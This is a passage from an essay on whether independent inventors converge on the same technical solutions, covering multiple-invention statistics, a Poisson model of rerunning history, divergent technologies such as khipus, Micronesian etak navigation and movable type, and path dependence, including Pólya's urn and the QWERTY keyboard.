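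- The artefact is the particular thing someone makes, with its own shape, size and materials, such as a cart with two elm wheels 60 cm across.

All four methods share a principle but use three or four mechanisms, depending on whether rollers and wheels count as one, and there is almost no limit to the number of artefacts. Different minds would probably use the same principle to move stones, but they would almost certainly build different artefacts. The interesting disagreements are mostly about whether they would use the same mechanisms.

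Dennett suggests how to judge how much similarity to expect. If no option is much better than the others, then the more options there are, the more surprised we should be to find that aliens chose the same one as us. He wouldn't be surprised if they shared our arithmetic, because arithmetic is true and variations on it aren't. Nor would he be surprised if their computers used binary, since there are good engineering reasons for it. Counting in tens would be odder, unless they also had ten fingers or ten has some advantage that nobody has noticed. The Maya, after all, counted in twenties. But if the aliens wrote the numerals 1, 2 and 3 as we do, he would conclude that there had been some contact between us, because countless other shapes would work just as well.

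By this reasoning, minds should usually agree most about principles and least about artefacts. Tight constraints can extend the agreement to some features of the artefacts themselves. Dennett expects alien swimmers to be streamlined, for example, because energy is always limited and a badly shaped body wastes it. Physics then determines part of the body's shape, but not its colour or material.

Comparing living things with human engineering gives a rough test of convergence, because both solve problems under the same physics. Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, made this comparison using TRIZ, a Russian system that classifies inventions by the general ideas behind them. Their extended version covers 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions, according to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*. Vincent's team found that the principles behind biological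 and technological solutions were only 12% similar. Technology mostly solves problems by changing how it uses energy, while biology relies more on information and structure. According to *Organismal Design and Biomimetics*, technology relies on energy 60% of the time and biology 5%.

This figure is surprisingly low if physics leaves few good solutions, but we can't learn much from it about principles in the sense used here, because TRIZ's principles, such as dividing an object into parts or adding a counterweight, are closer to mechanisms. Biology and technology also work under very different conditions. A factory can melt steel, whereas an animal has to grow its skeleton at body temperature and stay alive throughout. Evolution also isn't a general intelligence. Minsky estimates that it took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, whereas people took hundreds of person-years. So the 12%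 is weak evidence about what two intelligent engineers would do with the same materials.

The work of Vincent and colleagues is better evidence that there are more good mechanisms than engineers once thought. They were trying to make it easier to transfer ideas from biology to technology. Such transfers had already produced some significant and successful devices over the previous 50 years. In those cases, engineers got a usable solution by copying an organism.

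## Independent invention

If physics leaves few good solutions, people working independently on the same problem should often reach the same one, and sometimes they do. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office a few hours apart. Such cases are called multiple inventions, or multiples.

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, from calculus to the sewing machine. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected about 260. He argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), and that the discoveries made only once are therefore the ones that need explaining. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011) that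 two or more teams invented almost every significant new technology at about the same time.

Only one of Lemley's explanations for multiples is premise 3, that inventions depend on fixed physical principles and so work only in certain ways. The others are about timing and starting points. A new demand sets many people looking for the same product, or a part becomes cheap enough to make an old idea practical. Most inventions are also small steps from earlier ones, so people who have reached the same step tend to take the same next one. Lemley also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who thinks multiples become common when many people have access to the same knowledge. If Mokyr is right, two inventors may agree mainly because they learned the same things, and their agreement is weak evidence about what a mind that started with different knowledge would invent.

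Lists of multiples also can't show how common multiples are, because nobody compiled a matching list of inventions with only one inventor. Even a complete list of those would be hard to interpret, because people have little reason to reinvent something once it is widely known.

### Potter's count

In 2025 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, tried to measure the rate in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. He started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and kept those from 1800 to 1970, which gave him about 190. For each, he looked for three kinds of rival effort:

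- Someone else described the idea, including a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it turned out that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926. He probably never built one.
- Someone else made a serious attempt. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia using high pressure and a metal catalyst, which was roughly the right approach, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch got it to work.
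- Someone else succeeded or came close. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both made light bulbs, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

Potter found rival efforts of some kind for 105 of the 190 inventions (55%), and more than one success or near-success for 72 of them (38%). The rates were similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions. The overall rate didn't change much between 1800 and 1970, though successes and near-successes may have become less common in the twentieth century.

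Potter tried to leave out copied inventions. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after examining a sample of Goodyear's. Peter Durand seems to have patented Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. Other cases were harder to judge, and Potter generally trusted historians who called two efforts independent.

This is good evidence that few of these inventions depended on one irreplaceable person. It is weaker evidence that problems have few solutions, because Potter counted inventions, not problems. In the 1880s Carl Auer von Welsbach invented the gas mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a gas flame. It lit rooms well, but that doesn't make Welsbach another inventor of the light bulb. Two people who solve a problem in the same way are counted as a multiple, but if their solutions differ, the count may include two inventions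 with one inventor each, or leave one out. Testing premise 3 would require starting with a list of problems and looking up every solution that worked.

### Famous inventions and ordinary ones

Other attempts to measure the rate have produced much lower figures. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several of them.

| What researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Scientists in 1966 who said someone had already beaten them to their current project | 1.2%, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
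| Protein structures that more than one team worked out independently, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patent applications that led to a formal dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |
| US patents that someone reinvented in a later decade | At most about 8% |

The 2.5% comes from doubling 1.2%, on the assumption that the average scientist was halfway through a project. The 8% is a rough upper limit. In one large sample, examiners later cited about 14% of patents to reject another application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections caused the whole application to fail, and 57% of 14% is 8%. He gives the figure little weight because some of those applicants may have been adapting a patent they had read, while other people may have dropped a project after finding the patent.

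Most of the gap between 38% and these figures probably comes from the choice of inventions. Potter's list contains only inventions that changed history, and important problems often attract many people. Potter explains his high rate the same way. Clancy reports that in one database, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Potter also counted near-successes and efforts that could be years apart, while most of the lower figures count only cases where two people finished the same thing at about the same time. Historians have also searched much harder for rivals of famous inventors like Edison than for rivals of people who patented minor improvements.

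Small differences in the annual rate of discovery can have large long-run consequences. If the chance that someone else will make a discovery is 2.5% a year, there is a 60% chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of science and technology is fairly robust but the branches and twigs aren't. That seems right, and it limits what a forecaster could infer from human technology about another civilisation, which would be more likely to share our electric motors than our hinges.

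### How similar were the designs?

Independent inventions can be nearly identical or only loosely similar. One of the closest matches is the process for making aluminium, the first example of simultaneous discovery in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently dissolved aluminium oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passed an electric current through the mixture. The current splits the oxide, and liquid aluminium collects at the bottom.

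Chemistry rules out most other ways of making aluminium. Aluminium binds to oxygen so strongly that heating the ore with charcoal, which works for iron, doesn't yield usable metal at ordinary furnace temperatures. Passing a current through aluminium compounds dissolved in water produces hydrogen instead of the metal. Melting the oxide alone requires about 2,050 °C. Molten cryolite dissolves the oxide below 1,000 °C and conducts the current without breaking down before the oxide does.

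In 1885, shortly before Hall and Héroult developed their process, the Cowles brothers began heating aluminium oxide with carbon and copper in an electric furnace. This produced an alloy of copper and aluminium rather than the pure metal. Inventors therefore found two mechanisms within about a year, and two of the three efforts used the one that proved much better for making pure aluminium. Smelters still use it after 140 years of looking for improvements, which is about the strongest historical evidence we can expect for premise 3.

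Two people succeeded in the same year because generators had recently made large electric currents affordable and chemists had already published a good deal about aluminium and cryolite. They used the same method because of the properties of aluminium oxide, which would be the same for anyone. Stainless steel is a similar case. Potter quotes a description of its discovery by seven men in four countries who didn't know of each other, and every stainless steel relies on chromium to form a protective film.

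The jet engine is a looser case of independent invention. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had engines running in 1937. Each engine compressed air, burned fuel in it, and used the hot gas to spin a turbine that drove the compressor. Both men chose a centrifugal compressor, which flings the air outwards from a spinning wheel. But the gas flowed inwards through von Ohain's turbine and along the shaft through Whittle's. Von Ohain's first test engine burned hydrogen, and Whittle's burned liquid fuel. Most large jet engines since then have used a different compressor, which pushes the air straight back through rows of blades. Other engineers were already working on that design in the 1930s. Whittle and von Ohain may have chosen the same kind of compressor because it was easier to build at the time, rather than because it was the best one physics allows.

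Steam turbines differed even more. In Gustaf de Laval's 1882 turbine, the steam expanded all at once and hit a single wheel at very high speed. Two years later Charles Parsons spread the expansion over many sets of blades, so the steam moved more slowly. Potter lists the steam turbine as a multiple invention but notes that the two were of different types. By the distinction between principle, mechanism and artefact, Hall and Héroult shared a mechanism, while de Laval and Parsons shared little more than a principle. Potter's 72 cases include both kinds, and nobody seems to have sorted them by kind.

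Patents occasionally provide something like an experiment, because they stop rivals from using the obvious solution. Lemley describes how James Watt's broad patent on the steam engine drove other inventors to look for different designs. Lemley says one of these designs, which used high-pressure steam, finally made steam engines practical. If Watt's rivals had been free to copy him, they might have taken longer to find another good solution.

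### A rerun of history

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance could explain how often people independently make the same discovery. His model can also be used to estimate how much would change if the same period of history happened again.

Suppose that a certain number of inventions are within reach, and that successful inventors land on them at random, like raindrops on paving stones. Some stones get several drops and others stay dry. If an invention gets μ inventors on average, the chance that it gets exactly k of them follows the Poisson distribution:

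P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

The chance that nobody makes the invention is P(0) = e^(−μ). The chance that exactly one person does is μe^(−μ). Historians only see inventions that somebody made, and among those, the share with two or more inventors is

M = 1 − μe^(−μ) / (1 − e^(−μ)) = 1 − μ / (e^μ − 1)

If M is 38%, as in Potter's stricter count, μ is about 0.89. Then e^(−0.89) is about 0.41. So out of 1,000 inventions within reach, 411 get no inventor, 365 get one and 224 get more than one. (224 is 38% of the 589 that somebody makes.)

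If the years from 1800 to 1970 happened again under the same conditions, each of Potter's 190 inventions would again have a 41% chance of being missed. People would make about 112 of them again, along with about 78 others that nobody actually made in that period.

The answer depends heavily on which rate goes in.

| Rate | Share with rivals (M) | Average number of inventors (μ) | Share missed in a rerun |
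| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potter, any rival effort | 55% | 1.44 | 24% |
| Potter, successes and near-successes | 38% | 0.89 | 41% |
| Scientists' projects in Clancy's review | 2.5% | 0.05 | 95% |

Potter's looser count includes people who only described an idea or tried and failed, so the 24% is too optimistic if a rerun has to produce something that works.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports that he tested the model in 1978 and found that it predicted almost all the variation in the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that technical progress is largely indeterminate, because the model implies that people never make a large proportion of possible discoveries.

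That conclusion depends on some strong assumptions:

- Every invention is equally easy to find.
- One inventor's success doesn't affect anyone else's chances.
- Historians know about every successful inventor.
- The rerun has the same number of inventors, working for the same length of time on the same range of problems.

Some inventions are easier to find than others. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four datasets of scientific discoveries, including Merton's, and found more discoveries with many discoverers than the Poisson model predicts if all discoveries are equally findable. For a given share of multiples, such differences in findability can only raise the proportion that people miss. In the extreme case, 72 of Potter's inventions were practically certain, and the other 118 were each unlikely, drawn from an enormous pool of possibilities. A rerun would then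 produce the same 72 and almost none of the 118. So with the other assumptions in place, between 38% and 59% of the inventions would come back.

The assumption that inventors don't affect each other has the opposite effect, and may matter more. People usually stop working on a problem when they hear that someone has solved it. Suppose rivals would complete a given invention at an average rate of 0.24 a year, but news of the first success stops them all after two years. The chance that at least one rival finishes in those two years is 1 − e^(−0.48), or 38%. Without the first inventor, the chance that nobody would make the invention in the next 20 years is e^(−4.8), or less than 1%. A 38% rate of repeated invention is therefore compatible with a history in which others would have made nearly every invention within 20 years if its first inventor hadn't.

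Missing records also make inventions look less certain to happen than they were. Simonton thinks lists may greatly undercount multiples, especially those with only a few contributors. I wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for important inventions was well below 41%, but we can't tell from the count.

Li and colleagues reject the Poisson model but keep Merton's conclusion that major discoveries are inevitable, because they think someone else would have made them in a slightly different form. One of their examples is Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's work in 1936 on the limits of mathematical proof and computation. Turing used his tape machines, while Church used the lambda calculus, a system for manipulating functions written as strings of symbols. The two systems can compute exactly the same things but look nothing alike on the page. Li and colleagues count this as a multiple, which is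 reasonable if the question is whether science would have got the result without Turing, but it's a poor example of two people finding the same solution.

### When news stopped travelling

Nearly all the inventors in these counts could draw on the same published science. Wars have sometimes interrupted that access, and Clancy discusses what happened then.

During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences largely stopped. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less similar each year of the war. This stopped once journals could circulate again, but the two sides didn't fully converge.

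The Cold War lasted much longer. Soviet mathematicians built whole fields that Americans had hardly worked on, partly because of the influence of Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold. Around 1990 the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had defeated him for 20 years. Soviet researchers had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

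These cases suggest that isolated groups choose different problems, even when they start with the same textbooks, but not that they solve the same problem differently. It's also unclear how much each side in the Cold War had missed. Clancy notes that the arrival of Soviet mathematics didn't obviously transform American mathematics as a whole. Perhaps both sides had already found the most important ideas, or those ideas had crossed the border anyway.

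### The Americas and Eurasia

The longest natural experiment began when people settled the Americas more than 10,000 years ago, before anyone farmed there or in Eurasia. The populations of the two regions then developed separately until 1492, apart from contact in the Arctic and a brief Norse settlement.

People in both Eurasia and the Americas took up farming. People in southwest Asia were growing wheat and barley more than 10,000 years ago, and people in Mexico began growing squash at roughly the same time and maize later. People in both regions also built cities, in Mesopotamia by about 3500 BC and on the coast of Peru by about 2600 BC. Mesopotamians were writing by about 3200 BC, and Mesoamericans by about 300 BC. Eurasians smelted copper by about 5000 BC, and people in the Andes were probably doing so in the first millennium BC.

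Some of these gaps are thousands of years long. According to *Revolutions in Chemistry*, Merton argued that discoveries made far apart in time can still be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time" if the societies had accumulated similar knowledge. It is fair to apply this argument to solution convergence, which doesn't predict dates. But it makes the theory harder to test, because a late invention can always be explained by saying the society wasn't ready for it.

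Barnett and colleagues, who founded the company Mechanize to automate all human work, draw a very strong conclusion from parallels like these. They think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses. In their view, "there is often only one efficient method of solving problems that societies face". Their main evidence from isolated societies is a list of things the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common in 1519, and some items on it hold up better than others.

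| Claimed similarity | Aztecs and their neighbours | Spain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrigation and terraces | Yes, from long before the Aztecs | Yes, much of it from Roman and Arab engineers |
| Street grids around plazas | Straight streets and canals around a sacred precinct in the capital | Mostly irregular medieval streets; grids became standard in the American colonies |
| Zero | Best known from the Maya | Came from India through the Arab world |
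| Cotton cloth | Made from American species of cotton | Made from Old World species that came from the east |
| Currency | Cacao beans and lengths of cotton cloth | Metal coins |
| Standing professional armies | Some elite warriors, but mostly men called up for a campaign | Permanent forces only beginning to develop |

Spain had borrowed many of these things from elsewhere, so the comparison is between Mesoamerica and Eurasia. This doesn't weaken the argument, because the two were still separate. The street grids and the armies look like doubtful examples. Cotton is a better example than Barnett and colleagues suggest, because people in the two hemispheres domesticated different wild plants and then spun and wove the fibres in much the same way. Zero is also a strong example. Mathematicians in India and Mesoamerica both wrote large numbers by giving each position a different value, and anyone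 who does this needs some way to mark an empty position.

Writing may be the best case. Barnett and colleagues mention only that people wrote on different materials, such as clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark paper. But Maya writing and Mesopotamian cuneiform both combine signs for whole words with signs for syllables. The signs look completely different, as Dennett's reasoning about alien numerals would lead us to expect.

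The evidence is weaker for the claim that separate societies invent things in the same order. In Mesopotamia, people smelted copper long before they built cities. Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, had perhaps 100,000 inhabitants at its height and no metal tools. Metalworking reached Mexico only later, apparently from South America, and nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived.

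Barnett and colleagues also include the wheel among the things that civilisations developed independently. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that Mesoamericans put wheels on small figures, which he calls toys, but never built carts, even though the Maya had wide paved roads. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull carts. Drago rejects this because people could have used handcarts or wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas, which can pull a small cart.

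Drago is right that a wheelbarrow would have been useful. But Europeans had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in the Middle Ages, so the idea seems much less obvious than it looks. It is therefore doubtful that Mesoamericans considered wheeled transport and rejected it. Their case still counts against Barnett and colleagues, because it means people can leave a good solution unused for a very long time, even when they have all the parts.

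Drago's other main objection is that their theory may be impossible to refute. If a society lacks some technology, a defender can say that the technology wasn't decisive there, or that the society would have got it eventually. He points out that most societies now have wheels and states because these spread from elsewhere, which isn't evidence that every society would have invented them.

Another objection is that history can depend on small events, such as one officer's decision not to report a false nuclear alarm, and that many small differences would add up to very different technologies. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can predict the order or date of inventions, but a weaker reason to doubt that inventors would reach similar solutions. If a war had delayed the aluminium industry by 50 years, the industry's founders would still have had to separate aluminium from oxygen.

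The biggest weakness of the Aztec–Spanish list is that Barnett and colleagues chose the similarities after the fact. Someone else could as easily list iron, glass, ploughs, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, none of which the Aztecs had. A fairer comparison would start with problems that both societies faced:

- To write large numbers, people in both hemispheres used position and a zero.
- To make cloth, both spun and wove plant fibres.
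- To cut hard materials, Eurasians came to rely on iron and steel, while Mesoamericans mostly used obsidian, a volcanic glass with an extremely sharp edge.
- To move goods overland, Eurasians used carts and pack animals, and Mesoamericans used human porters.

These examples include two agreements and two disagreements, far too few to give a rate. The disagreements partly reflect what was available, since Mesoamericans had plenty of obsidian and no oxen. The agreements are between people with the same kind of brain and hands, so they can't show how far a mind of another design would have agreed. Even human societies differed in how they kept records. The Incas governed millions of people using knotted cords instead of writing.

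## Divergent technologies and path dependence

Inca knotted cords, or khipus, are probably the best-known case of people meeting a common need with an unusual technology. Defenders of solution convergence usually reply to such cases that the society had different materials, needs or animals, or that its technology was a dead end that something better would have replaced. A case is strong evidence against convergence only if these replies fail and the solutions differ in principle or mechanism, not just as artefacts.

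### Knots instead of writing

A khipu is a main cord with other cords, sometimes hundreds, hanging from it. In 1912 Leland Locke worked out how the knots record numbers. Each cluster of knots is a digit in base ten, with units at the bottom of the cord and higher powers of ten further up. To record 352, the maker tied three simple knots near the top, five in the middle, and a long knot with two turns at the bottom. An empty stretch of cord stood for zero. Some khipus have a cord that gives the total for a group of others, so scholars can check their readings.

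Like khipus, early Mesopotamian writing consisted largely of accounts and stored information outside anyone's head as an arrangement of distinct signs. Khipus also use place value, as do the number systems of India and the Maya. But khipu makers recorded information with knots, colours and the twist of the fibre instead of marks on a surface.

Materials don't explain this difference well. Andean people had plenty of cotton and llama wool, but they also had clay, and they painted elaborate scenes on their pots. Needs don't explain it well either, since Inca officials had to keep track of people, labour and stores much as Mesopotamian officials did. Cords did have one practical advantage in the mountains, since a runner could carry them a long way without breaking them.

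Whether khipus were a dead end is harder to judge. Writing can record any sentence, and nobody has shown that khipus could. In 2017 the anthropologist Sabine Hyland described two khipus that villagers in Collata, Peru, said were letters. She counted 95 different kinds of cord, about as many as the signs in some syllable-based scripts. But the Collata khipus date from the eighteenth century, so their makers may have been imitating Spanish writing. We also can't infer much from the decline of khipus, because Spain had conquered the state that used them. According to World History Commons, historians have a similar dispute about whether China and the Islamic empires were inherently "blocked systems" or whether Western competition disrupted their development.

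### Gold from the inside

Gilding makes an object look like gold while using little gold. European smiths usually added gold to the outside, as thin leaf or dissolved in mercury. Many Andean smiths instead mixed gold into copper and then removed copper from the surface. *Depletion gilding, innovation and life-histories* (Sáenz-Samper and Martinón-Torres, 2017) describes how copper at the surface of the alloy reacts with oxygen to form a scale, which the smith removes by rubbing it or soaking it in plant acids. The smith repeats the process until the surface is mostly gold. The golden layer can be less than a hundredth of a millimetre thick.

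Both methods work because only the surface has to be gold-rich, but one adds gold and the other removes copper. The archaeologist Heather Lechtman, who did much of the early work on the Andean method, attributed it to a belief that an object's golden appearance should come from within it. Andean smiths also knew how to add gold, so a lack of alternatives can't explain the method. *A review of gilding techniques in South America* describes how Moche smiths on the coast of Peru plated copper with gold electrochemically, without a battery.

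If Lechtman is right, the smiths weren't quite solving the same problem as Europeans, since they cared about what was inside the object as well as how it looked. But the belief can't have been universal. Sáenz-Samper and Martinón-Torres examined 44 objects from the Nahuange period in Colombia, roughly AD 100 to 1000. Many had a golden layer on the back, which averaged about four thousandths of a millimetre thick in the five objects measured. Someone had carefully polished the gold off the front to show the pink alloy underneath.

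The smiths didn't want the gilding, which repeated heating and hammering had probably produced by accident. Depletion gilding therefore looks easy to discover for anyone who works such alloys. Smiths at Ur, in Mesopotamia, seem to have used it in the third millennium BC. The evidence suggests that different peoples could easily find the same mechanism and then disagree about whether it was useful.

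### Islands that move

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins compared navigators on a US Navy ship with navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia. The Navy team plots the ship's position on a chart that shows the sea from above, with the islands fixed and the ship moving.

A Caroline Islands navigator sails without a chart and imagines the canoe staying still while the islands move past it. He keeps track of one island, which lies to the side of the route and is usually out of sight. He has memorised the points on the horizon where certain stars rise and set, and he knows which of these points the island will line up with at each part of the voyage. When he judges that it has moved from one point to the next, he has completed a stage, called an etak.

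Suppose a canoe sails 100 km north and the reference island is 50 km west of the halfway point. The island is north-west of the canoe at the start, due west halfway, and south-west at the end. If the star points are 11.25 degrees apart, as on a 32-point compass, the voyage has eight stages. Those in the middle are about 10 km long and those at either end about 17 km. (Real star points are less evenly spaced.) Since the navigator can't see the island, he must estimate his speed from the feel of the canoe and the water. He uses the etak system to keep track of that estimate.

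Hutchins argues that Micronesian and Western navigators solve the same computational problem by combining what they know about direction, distance and landmarks. They share this principle but use different mechanisms, since they represent the problem differently and take different steps to solve it. The Micronesian method works well. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Caroline Islands, guided a canoe about 4,000 km from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments.

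The materials available to Caroline navigators explain why they had no paper charts or magnetic compasses, but not why they imagined the islands moving. They may have done so because a navigator working entirely in his head has less to remember if he follows a single changing bearing. If so, the method is partly a response to the limits of human memory, and a mind with a different memory might have no reason to use it.

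A stranger can use a chart in any mapped sea, while a Caroline navigator has to memorise star points for each route. That advantage probably helped charts spread. Etak still served people who sailed regularly between the same islands, since they had little need of a method that strangers could use.

### Wheels without carts

Some wheeled figurines from Mesoamerica are clay dogs with holes through their feet for an axle and a clay disc at each end. Their makers knew the mechanism of a cart but moved goods with porters, who each carried perhaps 23 kg using a strap across the forehead.

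Macmillan's history textbook *Trade and Technology* gives the explanation that Drago rejects, a lack of large draft animals. Historian Richard Bulliet's *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975) offers it some independent support. In the first millennium AD, people across much of the Middle East and North Africa largely gave up carts, which they had used for thousands of years, because pack camels were cheaper. They still knew about the wheel, but it wasn't worth using with the animals and roads they had.

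Roads also depend on earlier choices. The Incas built tens of thousands of kilometres of road for people and llamas, with stairways on steep slopes. Carts don't climb stairs easily, so every new stairway made wheeled transport less attractive. Even if someone in Cusco had invented a good cart, they would have needed different roads to use it.

### Movable type

In the 1040s a Chinese printer named Bi Sheng carved characters into small pieces of clay and baked them hard. To print a page, he set them in an iron frame on a plate covered with resin and wax, warmed the plate, and pressed the type level as the mixture softened. After printing, he warmed the plate again to release the type. Around 1450 Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz with metal type. He cast many copies of each letter in a mould, and printed with oily ink and a screw press. Chinese printers used watery ink and rubbed the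 paper with a brush.

Asian and European printers both used reusable type, but they made the type and pressed the paper in different ways. The two inventions may not have been independent, since news of Asian printing could have reached Europe. Type soon dominated European printing, while most Chinese printers continued to carve each page into a wooden block until the nineteenth century.

The Chinese script explains much of why Chinese printers preferred woodblocks to movable type. Gutenberg needed fewer than 300 different pieces of type, while a Chinese printer needed thousands. Around 1300 the official Wang Zhen had more than 60,000 wooden characters carved. At 400 characters a page, that is as much carving as 150 pages of woodblocks. A printer using type also had to find each character and put it back afterwards. To reprint a book, the owner of the blocks only had to take them out of storage,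 while a printer with type had to set every page again.

Local needs explain this case better than they explain the khipu or etak, because Chinese printers knew about type and had good reasons to prefer blocks. The case still fits poorly with solution convergence, because the best way to print depended on a script that people had chosen more than two thousand years earlier, not on physical circumstances.

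### Which societies count?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected surprising cases of technological divergence in premodern societies. In *No True Scotland*, he says he has already answered the objections that all such technologies were frivolous, that materials or local needs fully explain them, and that they were obvious dead ends. He then considers the objection that these societies weren't true technological civilisations, so we can learn little from them about technology in general. He proposes admitting evidence from any complex society and then weighing each case on its own terms.

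He argues that every way of deciding which societies count as civilisations has a serious problem. If "civilisation" means a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on these things. If it means a society that left great works behind, the answer depends on what happens to survive. In the second century the Kushans built a wooden tower, perhaps 120 to 210 metres tall, in what is now Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned it down completely.

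Maas takes more seriously the idea that only technologies leading towards the industrial revolution should count. He replies that historians don't agree on what caused that revolution. The relevant earlier technologies are those used in mining if cheap coal was decisive, but printing matters much more if the exchange of ideas was. Until someone settles this, we can't use the criterion to decide which societies to leave out.

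I think the rule is right but incomplete. The khipu is evidence that people can run a large state without writing, whether or not the Incas were about to build steam engines. But the rule doesn't correct for selection bias. The cases above are well known because they are strange, so listing them exaggerates divergence, just as the Aztec–Spanish list of similarities exaggerates convergence.

Maas also quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change became more predictable once the "economic force field" of capitalism guided it. That seems plausible, because a firm with a worse method loses money. But when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, competition can also make a lead gained early by chance permanent.

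### How an accident becomes permanent

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, the economist Paul David connects path dependence with non-ergodicity. A process is non-ergodic if its starting point never stops affecting its later states. The cooling of a cup of coffee is ergodic, because the coffee eventually reaches room temperature no matter how hot it was at the start.

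The mathematician George Pólya described a simple example. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn now has two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After two draws there is a 1/3 chance that both were red, a 1/3 chance that both were blue, and a 1/3 chance of one each. In general, the chance of drawing red exactly k times in n draws is

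P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × [k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!] = 1 / (n + 1)

The first bracket is the number of possible orders, and the second is the probability of any one of them, so every total is equally likely. After 98 draws the urn has 100 balls, and anywhere from 1 to 99 of them could be red. As more balls are added, each one changes the share of red balls less, and the share can settle anywhere from 0 to 1. Two urns with identical rules usually end up with different shares. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority.

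Neither colour in this urn is better than the other. If red had an advantage, it would win eventually, but slowly if the advantage were small. Suppose an urn starts with 500 balls of each colour, and each red draw adds 11 red balls while each blue draw adds 10 blue ones. When the urn has grown to ten million balls, about 30% of them will typically still be blue. If each red draw adds 20 instead, blue will be below 1% by then. Similarly, a slightly better solution may take a very long time to prevail, even if it is bound to do so eventually.

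The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) described a process in which the better technology may never win. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buyer gets more out of a technology with more users, perhaps because spare parts and repairs are easier to find. If buyers value their preferred technology 2 units more than the other, and each existing user adds 0.1 units to a technology's value, a buyer who prefers A will still choose B once B is more than 20 users ahead. From then on, everyone buys B. One of the two technologies is certain to get that far ahead eventually, after 441 buyers on average, and each is equally likely to do so.

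Arthur also gave an example where luck plays no part. In it, all buyers have the same tastes, and the value of each technology depends on how many people have already adopted it.

| Earlier adopters | Value of A | Value of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first buyer chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. Every later buyer does the same, because B still has no users and is worth only 4. After 100 buyers, they all have a technology worth 20 when they could have had one worth 34.

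This depends on nobody planning ahead. A company that owned B and knew these figures could give it away to the first few dozen users and charge for it later. A general intelligence choosing for itself could also work out that B was the better investment if it knew how B would improve. Usually nobody knows that in advance, which is why the real cases are hard to settle.

### Keyboards and reactors

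Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in in 1985. Christopher Sholes had arranged the letters partly to reduce how often the typebars of early typewriters jammed. Offices bought the layout that most typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it, so it stayed after the jamming problem had gone. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

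Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy tests were badly designed and that Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the result, was probably involved in them. In a 1956 government study, ten typists needed about 100 hours of training on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed, and then improved less than typists who had practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also noted that QWERTY had beaten several rival layouts in the early years.

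Those who deny that QWERTY is a serious mistake seem to be right. If Dvorak's layout were 5% faster, a typist who spent 100 hours learning it would need about 2,000 hours of typing to get the time back. But this doesn't support the claim that different minds would converge on the same solutions. If the two layouts are nearly as good as each other, there is more than one good solution, and which one people use depends on history. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to arrange 26 letters on 26 keys, so it is extremely unlikely that an alien typist would have chosen ours. However, only the artefact differs between these layouts, since they all use the same mechanism of one key per letter.

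Nuclear reactors all use heat from a chain reaction in uranium, usually to drive a steam turbine, but they differ in mechanism. Most need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms, and a coolant, which carries the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Ordinary water slows neutrons over a short distance, so the core can be small, but it also absorbs some of them, so the fuel has to be enriched. Canada's reactors use heavy water, which absorbs far fewer neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium. Britain and France built reactors with graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant.

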